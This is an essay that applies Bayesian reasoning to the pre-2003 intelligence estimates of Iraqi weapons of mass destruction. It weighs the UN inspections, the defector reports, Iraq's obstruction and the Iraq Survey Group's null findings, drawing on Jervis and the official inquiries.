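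After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), now had far more freedom to search. President Saddam Hussein at first tried to hide the entire nuclear programme, but aggressive inspections forced him to admit it, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a summary of findings by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion.

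American analysts realised they had badly underestimated Iraq. Jervis (2010) argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* that they overlearned this lesson, which made them unlikely to miss real activity again but likely to read too much into what they saw. The discovery was a good reason to raise the concealment share, c, and to distrust inspections confined to declared sites. But it also showed that inspectors with freer access could uncover a hidden nuclear programme within months, which was a reason to expect a higher d from later inspections of that kind.

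### The disclosures of 1995

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had hidden Scud-type missiles and components from the inspectors, though it claimed to have destroyed them by late 1991. It also revealed much more about its biological weapons, declaring that it had once filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraq had disguised its main biological plant, Al Hakam, as a factory for biopesticide and animal feed, and had greatly expanded it between 1992 and 1994, during the inspections.

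Anyone following the case should have concluded that inspectors could easily fail to recognise a biological programme inside a civilian factory. But Kamel also told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programmes were moribund. Jervis notes that the public heard instead that Kamel had described continuing programmes. He can't say who spread this version or why intelligence agencies paid so little attention to what Kamel had actually said.

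Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its old weapons deserved some weight. Suppose an analyst put the probability that Iraq still had them at 0.8. She thinks Kamel would say they had been destroyed with probability 0.9 if that were true and 0.3 if it were false, since he might be lying or misinformed. The likelihood ratio is one third, which lowers her probability that Iraq still had the weapons to 0.57. She would be inconsistent if she cited Kamel as proof that Iraq could hide weapons but ignored him on whether any were left, unless she had a reason to trust him on one point and not the other.

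### Four years without inspectors

The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. Nobody searched on the ground during that time, so there was no null finding to weigh. The UN teams had been a major source of information for Western agencies, which did not then develop adequate sources of their own. According to Jervis, British intelligence eventually relied on five human sources, none of whom claimed first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes.

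A belief about present weapons can reasonably change without new evidence, because a government can start building them again. Suppose an analyst thought at the end of 1998 that there was an even chance Iraq had an active programme, and that if it had none, there was a 10 per cent chance each year that it would restart one. Her assumption about restarting would alone have raised her probability of an active programme to 0.67 by the end of 2002.

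That assumption was reasonable but wrong. In a note to *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), Jervis points out that if inspections had been the main obstacle, Saddam should have resumed his programmes once they stopped, as most observers expected. According to the Survey Group, he cared most about ending the sanctions, and starting any weapons programme would have put this at risk. He intended to rebuild his capability after the sanctions ended.

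### The October 2002 estimate

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded, in a joint National Intelligence Estimate for policymakers, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. The agencies also judged that they were seeing only part of Iraq's weapons work because Iraq was hiding the rest.

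Much of the evidence was about as likely if H was false as if it was true. For example, Iraq had bought aluminium tubes through intermediaries, and most agencies took the secrecy as a sign that the tubes were for enriching uranium. But sanctions also banned Iraq from importing such tubes for ordinary rockets, as the Department of Energy pointed out at the time. Iraq often used front companies even for legitimate goods. Analysts also associated certain tanker trucks with chemical weapons, but conventional munitions need safety vehicles too.

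The agencies also overestimated how many separate sources they had. Their belief in mobile biological laboratories depended heavily on an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. His reports also made analysts more confident in their estimates of the chemical programme. Jervis thinks this was not necessarily bad reasoning, since a government that builds one kind of banned weapon is more likely to be building others. But several of the estimate's conclusions then depended partly on one man, so analysts should not have treated them as independent support for one another.

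Jervis's main complaint about the use of evidence is that analysts did not ask what else they should have seen if their hypothesis was true. If Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, it should have been trying to buy other centrifuge parts besides the tubes. Mobile laboratories that handled biological agents should have had safety measures. American intelligence agencies had made a major effort to question Iraqi scientists around the world, with negative results. These scientists could have been lying, or a separate network could have been running the programmes, but the estimate should have discussed the results and made either argument openly.

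Negative reports were also less likely to reach the analysts. Jervis thinks that CIA officers seldom asked sources what they had not seen, and that the agency would probably not have passed on a report that a well-placed person knew of no weapons. This kind of filtering can make evidence against H look like evidence for it. Suppose that 20 well-placed Iraqis each have a 0.3 chance of reporting weapons activity if H is true and a 0.1 chance, through rumour or invention, if it is false. Two report activity and 18 report none. If their reports are independent given either hypothesis, the two positive reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of H. Including the other 18 lowers the ratio to about 0.1, which is strong evidence against H. An analyst who sees only the positive reports will therefore be confident of the wrong conclusion, even if she weighs each report correctly.

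### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it withdrew in March 2003. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that his teams had made 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. UNMOVIC found a few empty chemical warheads but no chemical or biological stocks.

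The inspectors did find that Iraq had broken the limits on missiles. In February 2003 a panel of experts examined the Al Samud II, and the UN then banned it and ordered its destruction, which was still under way when the inspectors left. Iraq had described the missile in its own declaration the previous December, so the finding was weak evidence about the inspectors' chances of finding something that Iraq was hiding.

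Suppose an analyst began with a probability of 0.9 for H, or odds of 9, and assumed no false alarms. If she gave the inspections a d of 0.3, her odds fell to 9 × 0.7, or 6.3. If she gave them a d of 0.8, her odds fell to 9 × 0.2, or 1.8. The last row of the table adds a later search with free access, whose d of 0.98 is its assumed chance of finding weapons that the earlier inspections had missed.

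| | Pre-war inspections with d = 0.3 | Pre-war inspections with d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| P(H) before the inspections | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(H) after they find nothing | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| P(H) after a later search with d = 0.98 finds nothing | 0.11 | 0.03 |

There were arguments for both values of d. The inspectors had less than four months. Jervis, citing the Butler review (the British inquiry into the intelligence), says they followed up only about half of the British government's leads. The Americans may not have passed on everything they knew. But d must have been higher for a nuclear programme, which needs specialised plant, than for a small biological one. An analyst could reasonably have become much less confident of the nuclear part of H and only slightly less confident of the biological part.

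An analyst also had to reconsider how far to trust whoever had recommended a site that turned out to be empty. Inspectors found nothing at a supposedly key biological facility, and they saw the aluminium tubes being used in artillery rockets. Suppose the analyst thinks an informant is reliable with probability 0.7. If he is, inspectors have a 0.6 chance of finding traces at each site he names. If he isn't, they have no chance. The probability that he is reliable falls to 0.48 after one empty site and 0.27 after two. She should then reconsider everything else she believed because of him, including any part of her original 0.9 that depended on his reports.

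Neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reassessed their estimates. The Butler review found their lack of interest in the inspectors' results "odd", and Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, still finds it puzzling. He conjectures that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers realised that war would come whatever they reported, and more or less stopped doing serious, unbiased work on the question. If he is right, the agencies' failure to revise their estimate is not evidence that they had weighed the inspections and found them uninformative.

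### No proof that the old weapons had gone

The inspectors had found neither weapons nor proof that Iraq had destroyed all the weapons it had made before 1991. Finding no weapons was evidence against H, but finding no proof of destruction could be evidence for it. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, an UNMOVIC working document, sets out the gaps in that proof. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction* lists it under 6 March 2003.

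In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out why silence normally counts against someone who could prove a favourable fact. Suppose four governments have 0, 10, 20 and 30 tonnes of a banned chemical, and each can prove its exact amount at no cost. If all stay silent, inspectors will assume that each has the average, 15 tonnes. The governments with 0 and 10 tonnes have less than that, so they prove their amounts. The average for the other two is now 25 tonnes, so the government with 20 proves its amount too. The government with 30 gains nothing by speaking, and inspectors can infer from its silence that it has the most.

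Applied to Iraq, this argument gives a reversal, the case in which a null finding raises the probability of H. Inspectors were looking for proof of destruction, which they could not obtain if Iraq still had the weapons. Let u be the probability that Iraq would fail to provide full proof even if it had destroyed them. Then:

likelihood ratio of the missing proof = 1/u

The weight of the missing proof depends on u, the probability that an Iraq without banned weapons would still have failed to prove it had none. If u was 0.05, the missing proof has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of hidden weapons. If u was 0.8, the ratio is only 1.25. People who said that Iraq could easily have cleared its name were in effect claiming that u was low.

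Suppose an analyst sets d at 0.3 for the weapons search and u at 0.8. The two null findings then have ratios of 0.7 and 1.25. If they are independent given H and given not-H, their combined ratio is about 0.88, which should slightly lower her confidence in H. If she sets u at 0.5 instead, the combined ratio is 1.4, and her confidence should rise. An analyst who became more confident of H after inspectors found no weapons was therefore not necessarily irrational.

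But the gaps in Iraq's accounts had worried inspectors throughout the 1990s, so they had probably already helped to raise the analyst's prior to 0.9. Only a new failure to explain them could count as further evidence. In December 2002, Iraq gave the UN a long declaration that was incomplete and mostly repeated old information. How much this failure counted depended on whether Iraq could have given a fuller account.

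### Why Iraq could not clear itself

Iraq had destroyed much of the proof along with the weapons, so it had few reliable records to show when it later wanted people to believe the weapons were gone. The Survey Group found that Iraqi leaders decided in 1991 not to declare the biological weapons programme and ordered the removal of all evidence of it. The group concluded that Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year and its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

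Staff at Iraq's biological programme had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces. Jervis, drawing on the Survey Group's work, writes that they would not account for it because they feared Saddam's anger. UN inspectors knew that Iraq could not account for some of its anthrax, but it would have been very hard for them to guess that officials were hiding its disposal from Saddam.

Iraq also had little to gain from a partial confession. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) argues that sanctions were likely to stay in place whether Iraq's leaders revealed more or kept denying everything. New revelations proved that earlier declarations had been false, and further denial left the questions open. In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, a government that proves its innocence benefits at once. Iraq could not expect that, and it had to confess to past lies before anyone would believe it.

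Braut-Hegghammer also points to principal-agent problems, in which subordinates don't do what their leader wants. *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of her seminar, describes Iraqi officials who kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Inspectors could therefore meet evasive officials whether or not the leadership had decided to cooperate.

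Another explanation is that Saddam wanted to leave some doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. According to the Survey Group, all senior Iraqi officials regarded Iran as the country's main enemy in the region. Jervis accepts that Saddam was trying to satisfy the UN while keeping Iran afraid, but finds the policy hard to understand even in retrospect. Iran was not eager to fight, and the bluff could not prevent an American attack.

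These explanations all raise u, and the Survey Group's experience supports a high value. The Group worked in occupied Iraq and could question the people who had destroyed the weapons, but it still could not complete the accounts. It judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of the 157 biological bombs, which left up to 25 unexplained, and it had no clear record of what happened to the bulk agent. Looting and the passage of time may have made its task harder. Even so, an Iraq without weapons plainly could have failed in 2003 to prove it had none.

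### Obstruction as evidence

Iraqi officials moved materials and records out of the back door while inspectors arrived at the front. They admitted activities only when inspectors confronted them with direct evidence. This behavior was positive evidence, so it needs its own likelihood ratio.

Suppose a government with hidden weapons obstructs inspectors 90 per cent of the time. If a government with nothing to hide does so 10 per cent of the time, obstruction has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of hidden weapons. If a government with no weapons but other secrets does so 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is only 1.5.

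Saddam had several other secrets. Jervis reports that he feared unlimited inspections would help the United States find and kill him. In the later 1990s, UNSCOM's investigation of how Iraq hid things led it to the organisations that protected him. The United States had used the inspections to gather intelligence, so his fear had some basis. The regime also saw private interviews between scientists and foreigners as a threat to its security, and worried that documents about its use of chemical weapons against Iran could lead to lawsuits.

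Analysts in 2002 could not have known all of this, and Jervis doubts that anyone would have believed it. But they could have allowed for motives they had not thought of, since a secretive dictatorship has many reasons to keep foreigners out of its offices. If they had put the probability of obstruction without weapons at 0.3, the ratio would have been 3 instead of 9.

In February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the Security Council intercepted orders telling military bases to remove traces of banned weapons. Analysts interpreted the orders as continuing deception, although a government that had abandoned its weapons would also want to remove residues before inspectors arrived.

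If obstruction is evidence for H, cooperation must be evidence against it. If the probability of obstruction is 0.9 under H and 0.6 otherwise, the likelihood ratio for cooperation is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. When Saddam agreed to readmit inspectors in 2002, however, American intelligence concluded that he did so partly because he was confident he could hide his weapons. Charles Duelfer, who later led the Survey Group, instead called the admission of inspectors a "key indicator" that Iraq did not have large stockpiles (quoted in PBS, 2004).

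Duelfer's interpretation is better about which way the evidence points. A government without weapons should be at least as willing to admit inspectors as one with weapons, which might admit them if it was confident of hiding the weapons. The size of the effect is less clear, because Iraq was facing invasion. The Independent reports Duelfer's finding that Saddam did not understand how much the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed his position until President Bush placed Iraq in an "axis of evil" in January 2002. Once he understood the threat, he had a strong reason to admit inspectors whether or not he had weapons. If that made the probability of admitting them 0.6 with weapons and 0.9 without, his decision had a likelihood ratio of 0.67.

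Obstruction also affects d. If officials keep inspectors out of a building, finding nothing there has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the ratio for the refusal itself depends on what other motives could explain it. An analyst should count both, but should not treat the building's unseen contents as a further reason to believe Iraq has weapons.

### Missing evidence interpreted as successful deception

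Three official inquiries examined how the agencies had reached their conclusions. The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that a shared presumption that Iraq had weapons had led analysts to interpret ambiguous evidence as proof and to ignore or minimise evidence against it. The Butler review, published the same month, found that British assessments tended to overreact to earlier errors. The American commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and had treated contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding them.

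Jervis quotes a CIA memo which stated that years of fruitless UNSCOM searches for biological production units "indicate they are well hidden". As with the lorry's secret compartment, the searches did make it more likely that any units which existed were well hidden, but the memo did not add that the searches also made it less likely that any existed, unless UNSCOM had no chance of finding them.

Analysts defended individual reports in the same way. Overhead photographs appeared to contradict one of Curveball's crucial claims, but analysts set them aside because they believed that Iraq had staged what the pictures showed. Iraq had practised deception before, but Jervis notes that the agencies had no series of recently exposed deceptions to support their belief that it was still going on. They treated continuing deception as a known fact when it was a hypothesis that needed its own evidence.

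Foreign intelligence agencies also thought Iraq had weapons, but their agreement gave less independent confirmation than it seemed to, because many of them relied on the same UN inspectors' reports and the same assumptions about Saddam. President Jacques Chirac of France was one of the few doubters, and according to Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, he remarked that intelligence services tend to "intoxicate each other". Jervis argues that political pressure can't have been the main cause of the error, since countries that opposed the war made it too.

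### Was the estimate reasonable?

Jervis criticises the agencies severely but largely defends their conclusion. In his view, analysts reasoning soundly would still have concluded that Iraq probably had active weapons programmes and a small stock of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. But they would have been much less certain, and would have explained that they were relying mostly on Iraq's past behaviour, not on specific new evidence. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit but not a criminal prosecution. He also thinks no responsible analyst could have concluded that the programmes had ended.

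The economist Charles Wolf defended the agencies more strongly in the Hoover Institution's *Absent Weapons Don't Imply Faulty Intelligence* (2003). He argued that an estimate is a probability, so one unexpected result doesn't show it was wrong. If the odds that Iraq had weapons were five to one, finding none "would hardly provide grounds for faulting the estimate". Only a run of unexpected results on unrelated questions would suggest that the estimators were doing something wrong.

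A single outcome provides some evidence about an estimate, although Wolf is right that an unlikely outcome can follow a good estimate. Odds of five to one leave a probability of one sixth that Iraq had no weapons. Someone who gave even odds assigned that outcome a probability of one half, so it favours her estimate over the five-to-one estimate by a factor of 3, and over an estimate that was 98 per cent sure of weapons by a factor of 25. The October 2002 estimate presented several of its main judgements as much more certain than five to one.

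The inquiries found that analysts had overcounted sources and had not considered other explanations, which would have been mistakes even if the weapons had turned up. Jervis doubts that anyone would have written such critical reports in that case. He is probably right, but that does not excuse the Iraq estimate, and it is a reason to examine successful estimates more carefully.

Wolf also argued, in agreement with President Bush, that wrongly assuming Iraq had no weapons was more dangerous than wrongly assuming it had them. This may justify acting on a fairly low probability, but it doesn't determine the probability. A decision made in March 2003 should have used the estimate as revised by the inspections, even if the revised figure led to the same choice.

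The strength of the case for revising the judgment that Iraq had weapons depends mostly on d, the probability that the inspections would have found them if they existed. If an analyst thought d was 0.3, her probability of 0.86 after the inspections fits Jervis's view that she should still have thought Iraq probably had weapons. If she thought d was 0.8, her probability of 0.64 still makes weapons more likely than not, but she could hardly have called them certain.

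More inspections could have made it probable that Saddam had disarmed, although, as Jervis argues, they could never have shown it definitively. Suppose an analyst began with odds of 9 to 1 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and each further round of inspections had an independent 0.3 chance of finding them if they existed. Ten rounds that found nothing would have lowered her probability that Iraq had the weapons from 0.90 to 0.20. If part of the programme was beyond the inspectors' reach, her probability would have fallen more slowly and then levelled off. In either case she would have learned more by waiting, although waiting had military and political drawbacks.

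### The Iraq Survey Group's search

After the invasion the Survey Group could go wherever it wanted, question captured officials and read the regime's documents. According to the Acronym Institute, the group's first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that it had found no weapons but had found remnants of programmes, including secret laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological research. Duelfer replaced him in January 2004 and published the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) that September.

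The group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no credible signs that Iraq had produced chemical weapons after that year. Iraq had abandoned its biological weapons programme in the mid-1990s. It had kept scientists and equipment that could have been useful later. For instance, it could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months using its existing chemicals and factories.

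The group's d was high mainly because it could follow up suspicions in ways that UN inspectors could not. Before the war, analysts judged the Musayyib ammunition depot to have the strongest link to chemical weapons storage. The group investigated it extensively and found no chemical weapons activity. At this and other depots, documents and interviews revealed ordinary explanations for movements that had looked suspicious from outside.

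The Iraq Survey Group's search still had blind spots. Iraq had too many conventional munitions to examine them all, and many of the intelligence service's sites had been looted or cleaned out. Detainees who feared prosecution had reason to keep quiet. Saddam's circle avoided writing things down, so there were also few documents to find. The Washington Times (2004) quotes Duelfer's warning that "one should not look for much of an audit trail on WMD". Failing to find a document therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The group found no written plan to revive the programmes, so it relied on interviews to conclude that Saddam had meant to do so.

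The British Iraq Inquiry quotes Duelfer as saying there was still a "possibility (though small)" of remaining weapons, and the Mail & Guardian reports that he did not expect to find militarily significant stocks. Between 2004 and 2011 American forces recovered almost 5,000 more chemical munitions. These were dangerous to the soldiers who handled them, but they all dated from the 1980s and were not part of the active programme that the 2002 estimate had described. The group's search had a much lower d for scattered old shells than for a working stockpile or factory, so 0.98 would have been far too high for a hypothesis that included every shell.

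On 7 October 2004, President Bush responded to the report by stressing that Saddam had kept the knowledge, materials, means and intent to produce weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The Survey Group supported much of this, especially on intent. But the hypothesis that Saddam intended to build weapons after sanctions ended is different from the hypothesis that he had them in 2003, and evidence for the first did not establish the second.

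### The claim that Iraq moved its weapons abroad

Some supporters of the war suggested that Iraq had sent its weapons to another country, usually Syria, before the invasion. If it had, even a thorough search of Iraq could have missed them. Wolf mentioned removal as one way the original estimate could have been right. According to The Washington Times, Syria was also the main route for Iraq's illicit imports from late 2000, so smugglers had a working route across the border, but the imports were not evidence that weapons had left Iraq.

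An analyst who took seriously the suggestion that Iraq had moved its weapons abroad should have given it a probability before the search began. Suppose that after the UN inspections she put the probability that Iraq had weapons at 0.86, with 0.82 for weapons that would still be in Iraq when the Survey Group arrived and 0.04 for weapons that would have been moved abroad by then. If the group had a 0.98 chance of finding weapons in Iraq and no chance of finding evidence of a transfer, its failure to find any would lower the total to 0.29. The probability of a transfer would rise from 0.04 to 0.20, which is still improbable, because the search had made weapons in Iraq much less likely.

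But the group could have found evidence of a transfer. Moving a large stockpile takes orders, drivers and guards, and the group could probably have questioned some of the people involved. According to the Arms Control Association, Duelfer told the Senate that the group had found no evidence of weapons going to other countries. If the group had a 0.8 chance of finding such evidence after a real transfer, finding none lowers the probability of a transfer to about 0.05 and that of H to 0.15.

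The group's findings about production weaken the claim further. Shells are easier to move out of a country than the factories that filled them, and the people who worked there would remember what they made. If Iraq had destroyed its stocks by 1992 and made no more, it had no stockpile to send to Syria in 2003. In an addendum of March 2005, the group judged it unlikely that the Iraqi government had transferred weapons material to Syria, but could not rule out that somebody had moved limited amounts unofficially. Even if that happened, the October 2002 estimate would still be wrong, because it described large stocks and active programmes under Saddam's control.
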